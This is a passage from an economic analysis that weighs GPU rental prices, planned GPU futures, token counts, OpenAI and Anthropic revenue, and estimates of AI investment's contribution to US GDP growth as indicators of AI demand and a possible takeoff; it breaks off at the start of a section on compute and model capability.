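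Between May and November, B200 rental prices rose 28 percent for spot rentals, 22 percent for 12-month contracts and 14 percent for 24-month contracts. The smaller increases for longer contracts point to a shortage that customers expected to ease, caused by growing use, late supply, scarce short-term financing or some combination of these. A lasting rise in costs, or a rush to reserve capacity for years ahead, should have raised prices for long contracts at least as much as for short ones.

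Comparing older and newer chips gives more ambiguous evidence. Early in the rise, the head of Silicon Data said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand neocloud rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had all risen 15 to 20 percent since January. After May, B200 rents rose faster than the others. Customers may have wanted the B200's extra memory and speed for agents, or H100 rents may have risen so high that the older chip was no longer worth the money.

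### What would futures add?

A futures contract fixes a price today for something in a later month. Suppose a startup expects to rent 1,000 H100s in June, which comes to 720,000 GPU-hours, and buys futures at $3 an hour. If rents are $4 in June, it pays its provider an extra $720,000 but earns the same amount on the futures. If rents are $2, it saves $720,000 on the rental and loses it on the futures. Either way, it pays a net $3 an hour, as long as its own rent moves with the index.

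CME Group, which runs large US futures exchanges, planned to launch H100 and B200 futures on October 5, 2026, based on Silicon Data's indices (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). Each contract would cover one month's rent (财联社, 2026, *AI算力开启金融化时代*). But in September, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that the US futures regulator wouldn't approve the contracts in time. A rival, Intercontinental Exchange, has announced futures on Ornn's index that would settle in cash rather than in GPU time (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*).

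Futures prices would help distinguish a shortage today from an expected shortage later. If the current rent were $4, a price of $2 for the following December would mean traders expected the shortage to ease, while a price of $4 would mean they expected it to last.

The B200 contract prices already allow a rough version of this test. If the rent in May was the same for 12-month and 24-month contracts, then customers in November were paying 22 percent more for the coming year but only about 6 percent more for the year after. With the May rent set to 100, the November rent was 122 on a 12-month contract and averaged 114 on a 24-month contract, so the second year must have cost about 106. Discounts for long commitments could account for part of the difference.

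Forward prices for GPU time will probably be less closely tied to current prices than those for oil. If oil for delivery next year is much more expensive than oil today, a trader can buy some now, store it and sell it later, which pulls the two prices together. Nobody can store an hour of GPU time, as 杨 points out, so its forward price will depend mainly on what traders expect and what they charge for taking on risk.

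Customers worried about supply can also push up forward prices. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some businesses were paying more than the current rate to secure GPUs for later. A high forward price might therefore reflect buyers' fear of a shortage, even if they have no particular view about AI progress.

A low forward price for the H100 would also be easy to misread, because it could mean either that traders expect less demand for AI or that they expect so many better chips that few people will want an H100. In the second case, total computing power might be growing very quickly. Futures on several generations of chips would help distinguish the two cases, because a collapse in demand should lower the prices of all of them, while a large supply of new chips should lower the prices of the oldest most.

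### What a jump in rents shows

A sharp rise in rental prices across several chips and contract lengths is good evidence that computing power is scarce now. This evidence is especially useful when capex is also rising, because scarcity makes it less likely that companies are filling data centers with machines nobody wants.

Like a chip order, a GPU rental price doesn't show what the customer wants the computing power for. In early 2026, AI labs were competing with image and video generation companies for the same GPUs.

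GPU rental prices may reflect demand from leading AI labs least, even though these customers matter most for a takeoff. The labs get much of their computing power through private four- or five-year contracts, which a spot index leaves out. They enter the shorter-term market mainly when they need more than they have reserved. A software-driven intelligence explosion on GPUs they had already reserved might therefore not affect rental prices at all.

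## Do token counts and revenue tell more than spending plans?

High GPU rents show that customers want machines, but rented machines may sit idle. Token counts show that models did some work, and revenue from AI products shows that somebody paid for it. Chip orders are weaker evidence of demand than token sales because a company can order chips for customers who never arrive.

Usage gives less warning than chip orders do. Customers can also pay for output and throw it away, so usage is evidence of demand but not necessarily of useful work.

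### The published counts

Google has published the most figures. Its models processed 9.7 trillion tokens across all its products in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, or 330 times as many, according to *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026). The total grew 6.7-fold in the second year, so it must have grown about 49-fold in the first.

Google also reports how many tokens its models process for customers who connect their own software to them through an API. The figure was 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 (Google, 2025). Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that it was nearly 32 billion a year later, after growing by roughly 40 to 60 percent every quarter.

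Microsoft and OpenAI have disclosed less. Microsoft told investors in April 2025 that Foundry, its platform for selling models to developers, processed 50 trillion tokens in March. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute. Both figures are more than a year old. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, publishes its token volumes continuously.

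| Series | What it includes | Trillion tokens a month |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | Search, the Gemini app, other products and the API | 9.7 (May 2024), 3,200 (May 2026) |
| Google, API | Customers' direct use of Google's models | about 300 (Q3 2025), 1,400 (Q3 2026) |
| Microsoft Foundry | Developers' use of models sold by Microsoft | 50 (March 2025) |
| OpenAI, API | Developers' direct use, without ChatGPT | about 260 (October 2025) |
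| OpenRouter | Use of many companies' models through one marketplace | about 2 (early 2025), 550 (autumn 2026) |

Adding these series together would count some tokens twice. OpenRouter passes each request on to a company that runs the model, so a request for a Google model could appear in both OpenRouter's and Google's totals. The API and marketplace counts also leave out labs' own use of AI for research.

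### Why tokens are a poor unit

The number of tokens a job takes depends heavily on how the customer runs the model. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Dubach reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced 218 million tokens on one suite of benchmark tests at its highest effort setting and about a tenth as many at its lowest. A company that raised this setting could multiply its token count without giving the model more work.

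Agents inflate the count further because they reread their own work. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, takes 20 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each one. If it sends the model everything so far at every step, the model receives 390,000 tokens in total, of which 29,000 are new and 361,000 are repeats.

Providers usually cache the results of processing repeated text and charge up to 90 percent less for those tokens, according to *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026). At that discount, the customer in this example pays as if the model had received only about 65,000 tokens. The average price per token therefore falls as people use agents more, even if no provider changes its prices.

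Token counts include tokens from free features that nobody chose to buy. Google's API handled between 16 billion and 22 billion tokens a minute in spring 2026, roughly a quarter of the company's total for May. Most of the rest presumably came from Google's own products, including the AI summaries above search results, which add to the total even when people scroll past them.

### Converting tokens into compute

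Models also differ in how much computing each token takes. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition with every parameter it uses, a rule that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). So:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The word "active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Tencent's Hy4 Flash uses 12 billion of its 224 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion.

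OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put Hy4 Flash at 56.6 trillion tokens over 30 days to early December 2026, and the free version of Nemotron 3 Ultra at 17.2 trillion:

| Model | Tokens | Active parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Flash | 56.6 trillion | 12 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (free) | 17.2 trillion | 55 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |

Nemotron processed less than a third as many tokens as Hy4 Flash but needed about 40 percent more computing. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. If it runs at a fifth of that speed in practice, Hy4 Flash's traffic would keep about 2,600 H100s busy and Nemotron's about 3,700.

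These estimates are rough. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the text before it, which grows as prompts get longer. It counts cached tokens in full, although they need much less computing. Producing new text also uses a chip less efficiently than reading a prompt does.

Even with an exact token count, it is hard to estimate how much hardware the largest companies need, mainly because they don't publish their models' active parameters. If Google's models use an average of 20 billion, processing its 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month would take the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, which would fit in a single large data center. If they use an average of 100 billion, it would take about 1.2 million, which would fill several.

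### What happened in November 2026?

For November, EconoTimes reported a 79 percent rise in paid tokens, a 39 percent fall in the average price and an 8 percent rise in spending. These figures are roughly consistent, since 1.79 × 0.61 is 1.09 and rounding could explain the one-point difference. But the article doesn't identify its source or the market it covers, so the figures may not describe the whole industry.

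The figures probably describe activity on OpenRouter. The two models the article singles out, Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, are among the most used there. EconoTimes' follow-up article, *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), also presents OpenRouter's data as an extension of the earlier report. Those data exclude subscriptions, purchases made directly from AI companies and free models. They show a similar pattern over a slightly different period. In the four weeks to mid-November, paid tokens rose 39 percent and spending hardly changed.

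On OpenRouter, 83 percent of the 374 paid models kept the same price throughout November 2026, and price cuts barely outnumbered increases (overfeed.news, *OpenRouter in November 2026*, 2026). Unless the cuts were to the most popular models, the average price customers paid fell mainly because they shifted toward cheaper models.

An invented example shows how that could produce the reported numbers. In October, customers use 17 million tokens of a model that costs $5 per million and 83 million tokens of one that costs 10 cents per million, and spend $93.30. In November, they use the same amount of the expensive model but 162 million tokens of the cheap one, and spend $101.20. Total tokens have risen 79 percent, spending has risen 8 percent and the average price has fallen 39 percent, although neither model's price changed.

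If the expensive model has 100 billion active parameters and the cheap one has 12 billion, the computing required rises by 35 percent. An observer could then report growth for the same month as 79 percent in tokens, 35 percent in compute or 8 percent in dollars.

One model can dominate token totals. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 326 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the 30 days to early December, more than the rest of the top ten models combined and about ten times as many as Claude Opus 5.5.

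### Falling prices and flat spending

"The price of a token" can refer to different things. According to MIT research cited by Dubach, the price of a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running the best available models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year because new models are larger and reason for longer.

The average price customers pay depends on which models they choose. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* measures this price in dollars per million tokens. Fortune (2026) cited the index in June when it reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, but the figure that doubled was apparently the average price. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the index peaked at $2.07 in late May and had fallen below $1 by October.

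OpenAI and Anthropic cut some prices, and companies sent more of their routine work to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model costs about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model.

Optimists expect lower token prices to increase use enough to make up for the lower revenue per token. They cite the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Token use has risen as prices have fallen, but an AI company's revenue grows only if use rises faster than prices fall.

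Spending rose with token use for most of the past two years. Tunguz reports that customers of Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, increased their token use 85-fold and their spending 29-fold between January 2025 and November 2026. But Phillips found that spending was flat in August and September 2026 even though token use kept rising.

OpenRouter calculates a price elasticity, which compares growth in use with the fall in price. An elasticity of 1 means that lower prices leave total spending unchanged. The elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to mid-November. Even 1.2 may be too high a measure of how strongly customers respond to price, because some of the growth would have happened anyway as developers built more agents.

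Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, calls OpenRouter "merely a slice of the market" but considers it a useful guide because many of its users want the most advanced models. OpenRouter's rankings cast some doubt on that view, since cheap models now process most of the tokens. Spending through OpenRouter could also stall while large companies buy more from the labs directly.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

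Revenue avoids several problems with token counts. A free search summary adds no revenue, and a cached token adds less than a new one. But revenue is a poor measure of how much subscribers use AI, because someone who asks one question a month pays the same fee as someone who asks a thousand.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026), though the company says it is "rapidly growing". An annualized figure extends revenue from a recent period, often one month, to a full year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That is only $40 billion a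 year, so revenue probably rose during the quarter and then leveled off.

Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 13.6 times as much as a year earlier. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, an annual rate of about $46 billion. Tunguz treats this growth as a counterpoint to the weak spending data, but the two don't conflict, because Anthropic's figures end in June, before spending through Ramp stalled. He also notes that Anthropic's quarterly sales growth jumped from 48 to 132 percent after its Opus 4.5 model cut the cost of a task. But Opus 4.5 was a better model too, so the lower cost may not have caused the jump.

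OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies count sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer spends $100 on a lab's model through a cloud company, which keeps $30. The lab can report $100 of revenue and a $30 cost, or just the $70 it receives. In September, many outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that this figure had been adjusted upward to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so the counting method also makes a large difference to its reported revenue.

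The full amount is a better measure of usage because it is what customers paid. The smaller amount is a better guide to how much a lab can afford to spend on compute. If the cloud company also reports the whole $100, adding its revenue to the lab's counts the customer's money twice.

Spending on Ramp, spending through OpenRouter and OpenAI's revenue all leveled off at some point between August and November. The three measures overlap, since Ramp's customers buy from OpenAI, but together they make a real slowdown in spending more likely than a quirk in one dataset. Two or three months is too short a period to show whether the slowdown will last.

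### Do shortages and subsidies distort usage?

If providers don't have enough machines, token counts measure how much they can supply rather than how much customers want. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that demand exceeded supply at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, partly because the companies wanted so much AI capacity for themselves. In July, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was still "supply constrained" (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

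A general shortage should raise token prices, but average prices fell, so the shortage may be mostly in frontier models. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and five days later OpenAI cut the price of its smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent (Tunguz, *There's not enough AI*). Brokers told The Information that some startups had spare capacity and were quietly looking to rent it out (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

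The opposite worry is that investors are paying for much of the usage. Phillips (2026) argues in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI companies are selling below cost, and that the gap is widening because GPU rents have risen while token prices have fallen. But the cost of a token also depends on how many tokens a GPU can process. If rents rise 28 percent and better software doubles each GPU's output, the cost per token falls by 36 percent.

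OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and its revenue covered less than half of its costs. Those costs include research and training future models, so the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI loses money on each request. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about twice its compute bill.

Temporary discounts show more clearly that low prices can inflate usage. From July 27 to August 14, OpenAI offered large discounts on two models, Terra and Luna. Their daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold, while use of the undiscounted Sol rose only 1.1-fold, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Most of the share the discounted models gained came from other labs' models, so OpenAI's count alone would have made customers switching suppliers look like a surge in demand. Nearly a third of the users who tried a discounted model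 kept using it, which is better evidence that they found it worth paying for.

Subsidies can also reach the labs through their customers. CFi.CN's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026) reports that large companies on OpenRouter tend to keep the savings from cheaper tokens, while growing companies with AI at the core of their products use more tokens. Many of those growing companies presumably depend on venture capital, so the labs would lose some revenue if that funding stopped.

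### Usage that would bear on a takeoff

Agents that complete long tasks without help would be more relevant to a takeoff than any rise in total tokens. An analyst can't identify them from token counts, because an agent stuck in a loop also uses a lot of tokens. If an agent uses a million tokens per attempt and finishes 300 of 1,000 jobs, and its successor uses 400,000 per attempt and finishes 600 of them, token use falls by 60 percent while finished work doubles. To notice the improvement, the analyst would need to know how many jobs the agents finished, how long each would have taken a skilled person and how often someone had to step in.

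The source of the money matters too. Dubach imagines a bank with $2 million to spend on AI contract review. If token prices fall tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts for the same $2 million. AI revenue could grow far beyond such budgets if companies paid for AI with money they now spend on wages. Some vendors are trying to reach that money by charging for results instead of tokens. A customer's renewal of such a contract after measuring the savings is much stronger evidence than a trial of a new tool.

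Companies that sell AI have offered examples of such savings, but most are hard to check. Pichai said that one team working on Google's Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year project in three months, but that was a forecast about a single team. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers who use its shopping assistant are 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase, but people who ask for help choosing a product may already be closer to buying one. A trial that gave the assistant to some customers at random would show how much of the difference it causes.

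Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that the heaviest business users are slowing their spending the fastest, which is especially hard to interpret. They may have run out of profitable uses for AI, which would be evidence against a takeoff. Or they may have learned to get the same work from cheaper models, which would mean that AI was becoming more useful per dollar. Kharazian leans toward the second explanation, saying that companies can now "use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done".

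## How much of US economic growth comes from AI investment?

Customers still spend far less on AI than companies spend on the machines that run it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts US investment in data centers, and in the computers and communications equipment that fill them, at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. That is enough to affect overall US growth, but estimates of AI's share of that growth range from 92 percent to less than zero, mainly because economists count different things.

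### How a purchase adds to GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a given period. Statisticians usually calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the other components of GDP include spending on goods made abroad. Suppose US companies buy $100 billion of servers, and 80 percent of the value comes from other countries. Investment rises by $100 billion, imports rise by $80 billion, and GDP rises by $20 billion, which is the value of work done in the US, such as assembling and installing the servers. The imports don't shrink the economy, because the subtraction only removes foreign production that was counted in investment.

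A spending category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate, after adjusting for inflation. If a category makes up 4 percent of GDP and grows by 25 percent, it adds one percentage point to growth, which is half the total if the whole economy grows by 2 percent. A small category can account for a large share of growth when the rest of the economy is barely growing.

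### The main estimates

The best-known figure is from Furman, who calculated in September 2025 that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP but 92 percent of its growth in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026), from the St. Louis Fed, added research and development (R&D) and data-center construction, and covered the first nine months of 2025. Its categories contributed 0.97 percentage points to growth (Signal Briefing, 2026), or 39 percent of the total. The share was lower partly because the economy grew faster in the third quarter. Neither estimate subtracted imports.

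After subtracting imports, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, because so much of the spending added to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea (Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year*). TD Securities also found almost no contribution for 2025 as a whole, and estimated that AI had lowered fourth-quarter growth by about 0.6 percentage points, according to FXStreet's *US GDP*. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* also subtracts imports, but puts the 2025 contribution at 0.4 percentage points.

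*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, published in July 2026 by Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, uses a method that falls between these approaches. It counts software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracts part of the net imports of computers. By this method, AI contributed 0.73 of the 2.1 percentage points of growth in the first quarter of 2026, or 35 percent, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, by Knightley at the Dutch bank ING, gives a similar figure of 36 percent for the year to the second quarter.

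The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA, which compiles US GDP, had first estimated 3.4 percent. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes part of the revision to the AI buildout and software. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment was already rising at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the first estimate. But BEA also revised AI-related imports upward, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that these imports subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added.

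Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, published the same month, attributes to AI investment about 1.3 percentage points of the economy's roughly 2 percent growth over three quarters. That is about 1.7 points a year, more than twice the Fed economists' figure for the first quarter, so Apollo probably didn't subtract imports.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted? | Contribution to growth |
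|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | Jan–June 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | No | 92% of growth |
| Patro and Rubinton | Jan–Sept 2025 | The same, plus R&D and data centers | No | 0.97 points, 39% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | About zero |
| TD Securities | Oct–Dec 2025 | AI-related investment | Yes, computers and semiconductors | −0.6 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Oct–Dec 2025 | Software, data centers, power, computers | Partly, computers only | 0.14 points |
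| Soto and colleagues | Jan–Mar 2026 | The same | Partly, computers only | 0.73 points, 35% |
| Knightley | Year to April–June 2026 | Computers, software, data centers | Yes, computers and semiconductors | 36% of growth |
| Apollo | Three quarters to Sept 2026 | AI investment, mostly software and computers | Probably not | 1.3 points, 65% |
| Econbrowser | July–Sept 2026 | Computers, software | Yes, computers and semiconductors | About zero |

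Contributions in percentage points are easier to compare than shares of growth, because a share can change when the growth figure changes, even if AI investment doesn't. For example, the Fed economists estimate that AI investment contributed 0.14 points in the last quarter of 2025. BEA first put growth in that quarter at 1.4 percent, which would make AI's share 10 percent. It has since revised the figure down to 0.2 percent, which would make the share 70 percent.

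### Why the estimates differ

Estimates differ partly because they treat software differently. Software investment makes up roughly 2 to 3 percent of GDP, so the 9.6 percent growth rate that Wiseman reported for the third quarter would by itself add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth. But software investment includes payroll systems and video games as well as AI tools, and it rose nearly every year before ChatGPT appeared. An estimate that counts all software therefore attributes to AI some growth that would have happened anyway.

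The equipment category can be too broad as well. Information-processing equipment includes medical instruments and photocopiers. Knightley shows how much the definition matters by calculating the share in several ways for the same period, the year to the second quarter of 2026:

| What Knightley counts | Share of growth |
|---|---|
| All information-processing equipment, software and data centers | 50% |
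| Only computers and software | 44% |
| Computers, software and data centers, minus net technology imports | 36% |

Even the strictest version includes ordinary office computers, so he rounds it down to about a third.

Another way to leave out ordinary spending is to count only what exceeds an earlier trend. Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment as a share of GDP and attributes anything above it to AI. It then adds data-center construction and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment, but leaves out software. Furman's recent work uses the same years as a baseline. Spending on data centers and their equipment is now 2.5 percent of GDP, and he counts 1.3 percentage points of that as above trend, so subtracting the trend cuts the measured size of the boom by about half.

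Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global compared investment in a range of categories, including software and R&D, with its 2011–2022 trend. They estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about half a percentage point larger than it would have been if that spending had stayed on trend. Their result is much less dramatic than Furman's 92 percent, even though the periods overlap and they counted more kinds of spending.

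The trend method has some support. Epoch AI notes that growth in computer investment since mid-2023 has closely followed both US imports of GPUs and Nvidia's sales to US customers. But nobody knows what companies would have spent without AI. If they have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI servers, the method will understate AI spending. Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates may also become less reliable with more time since the baseline years, because other changes in the economy will push spending away from its old trend.

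Imports are the largest source of disagreement between the estimates. For the last quarter of 2025, TD Securities estimated that investment added 0.7 points to growth, and the Fed economists estimated 0.75. But TD subtracted 1.3 points for imports of computers and semiconductors, while the Fed economists subtracted only 0.61 for net imports of computers and parts. That explains nearly all of the gap between their net contributions of −0.6 and 0.14 points.

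The Fed economists subtracted less partly because they left out separate semiconductor imports and partly because some imported computers go to households, which makes them consumption instead of investment. To allow for this, they scale down imports by the following weight:

weight = capital goods imports ÷ (capital goods imports + consumer goods imports)

If the US imported $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, excluding cars and food, they would count 60 percent of computer imports. But this weight reflects capital and consumer goods in general, and most of the recent growth in computer imports has probably been in servers, so their method may subtract too little.

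TD's method may subtract too much. Buying foreign equipment can't by itself reduce US production, so a negative contribution usually means that the calculation leaves out a matching entry, possibly inventories. Suppose $80 billion of server parts arrive in December, and companies install the finished servers in February. In the fourth quarter, imports and inventories both rise by $80 billion, so GDP doesn't change. An analyst who counts imports and investment but ignores inventories would conclude that AI had reduced GDP by $80 billion. Averaging over a year reduces this timing problem, which may be why TD's figure for all of 2025 is close to zero.

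Official figures may also undercount investment in semiconductors, Goldman argues, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). If customs officials record $10 billion of imported chips but surveys of business investment count only $7 billion, measured GDP will be $3 billion too low. Morningstar thinks correcting for this kind of error would raise AI's contribution to growth in 2025 from 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Goldman expects AI to add 0.2 points to growth in 2027 excluding the missing semiconductor investment, and 0.6 points including it.

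The import adjustment also depends on prices, because growth statistics are supposed to exclude inflation. Chip prices have risen steeply, so part of the increase in the import bill reflects higher prices for the same equipment. Knightley adjusts for this with a price index for electronic components. A different index would change the estimated volume of imports, and therefore AI's estimated contribution to growth.

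### What would have happened without the boom?

These calculations divide up the growth that occurred. They don't estimate how much the economy would have grown without AI. If the boom hadn't happened, some of the workers, electricity and borrowed money that went into data centers would have gone elsewhere. Furman made this point about his own 92 percent figure. He suggested that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced enough growth in other industries to replace about half of what AI added.

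He has since estimated the effect more carefully using FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. He fed in the above-trend spending on data centers and their equipment from mid-2024 onward, assumed that 75 percent of it went to imports, and let the model's central bank adjust interest rates in response. In the model, the buildout raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points by the third quarter of 2026.

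Extra spending equal to 1.3 percent of GDP raised GDP by only 0.3 percent, mainly because about one point went to imports. The remaining spending gave some Americans more income to spend, but it also raised interest rates, and in the model these effects roughly cancel out.

The 0.3 percent built up over a little more than two years, so it amounts to just over 0.1 points of growth a year. 方 (2026) reports in *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* that Goldman's latest estimate is also about 0.1 points. If the economy would normally grow by about 2 percent a year, the buildout accounts for roughly 7 percent of growth, far less than 92 percent or even 36 percent. Furman stresses that this is only one model, and it leaves out any productivity gains from AI.

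There are signs that AI has displaced other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, office and warehouse construction fell 13 percent and factory construction fell 22 percent, after adjusting for costs. Other causes are also plausible. Knightley links part of the decline to the end of a government program that had subsidized chip factories, and high mortgage rates have held back housing.

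AI may also have contributed to those high rates. Hatzius partly blames "AI-linked borrowing", along with large government deficits, for a rise of about one percentage point in long-term interest rates across developed economies since early 2026. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hatzius expects the increase to reduce GDP by a total of 0.6 percent if it lasts.

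The stock market has had the opposite effect. When share prices rise, shareholders feel richer and spend more. Goldman estimates that AI-related gains added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of consumer spending over the past year, equal to 0.25 percent of GDP. In Furman's simulation, including the stock market doubles AI's effect on GDP, from 0.3 to 0.6 percent.

Knightley's estimate is larger but less convincing. Household financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT's release, and he assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which gives about $500 billion in total extra spending. But he attributes the whole increase in wealth to AI, and share prices would probably have risen somewhat without it.

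Because of the wealth effect, GDP partly reflects investors' expectations. Shareholders can spend more because investors expect AI to be profitable, even if the profits never come. The effect can also reverse quickly. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that economic growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth merely stopped growing. Furman's model suggests that an end to both the data-center boom and the AI stock gains would cut growth by about half a point in the following year, well short of a recession.

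### Why the share says little about capability

AI investment's contribution to US GDP depends on where companies make the equipment. In the earlier example, $100 billion of servers added $20 billion to US GDP. If US factories had made every part, the same servers would have added $100 billion. A new chip factory in Arizona could therefore raise AI's share of US growth without adding any computing power.

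The contribution also depends on how fast spending rises. Suppose companies spend $400 billion on AI equipment in one year, $800 billion in the next and $800 billion in the year after. Ignoring imports, AI adds $400 billion to the growth of GDP in the second year and nothing in the third. Yet companies install just as much equipment in the third year as in the second, and the total stock keeps growing, so a falling contribution doesn't mean that AI is stalling. This could soon matter, because Hatzius expects the boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, though he expects AI investment to keep rising. Goldman forecasts that spending on AI hardware and intellectual property will reach an annualized $1.4 trillion, nearly 4 percent of GDP, by the end of 2027.

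A large contribution isn't good evidence of a takeoff either. In 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom, investment in information technology added 0.81 points to growth, according to Signal Briefing. That isn't far below the St. Louis Fed economists' figure of 0.97 points for 2025.

Investment statistics record the building of data centers. The effects of a takeoff should eventually appear in what the rest of the economy produces with them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) calculate that services from new data centers could soon make a contribution to GDP comparable to that of the investment itself, if prices and utilization don't change.

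Sales of AI services can rise without making the economy more productive. When a law firm pays $1 million for AI, statisticians count the payment as a cost of producing legal services. If the firm does the same work with the same staff and charges the same fees, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by up to $1 million, but the law firm's falls by $1 million. GDP grows only if the firm serves more clients, or if it needs fewer staff and the workers it no longer needs find productive work elsewhere.

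So far, there is little sign in the national statistics that AI is raising productivity. Soto and colleagues divided industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but the differences in growth between the groups have been fairly steady over time. If AI were responsible, those differences should have widened. Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, also sees no effect in the San Francisco Fed's measure of productivity, and Fortune (2026) reports that Kansas City Fed researchers found that a recent improvement was "not yet broad-based". Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs debatable.

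The lack of a clear effect doesn't rule out a large one later. Soto and colleagues point out that a worker may finish one task faster while the rest of the job takes as long as before, and that companies need time to reorganize around a new technology. Statisticians can also miss gains in services, where they often infer output from revenue. If AI lets an accountant do the same work for half the price, revenue falls, and measured output may fall too unless the price index captures the whole change.

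For now, Soto and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits "a buildout phase rather than the onset of broad-based displacement". They would see signs of a change if the productivity gap widened between industries more and less exposed to AI, if capital spending became linked to productivity gains, or if employment among the most exposed workers shifted lastingly.

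## Does more compute spending predict more capable AI, and how soon?

AI labs pay for all this equipment mainly because they expect it to produce better models and more revenue. How much better the models get depends on effective compute, which is the product of three things:

effective compute = spending × chip performance per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

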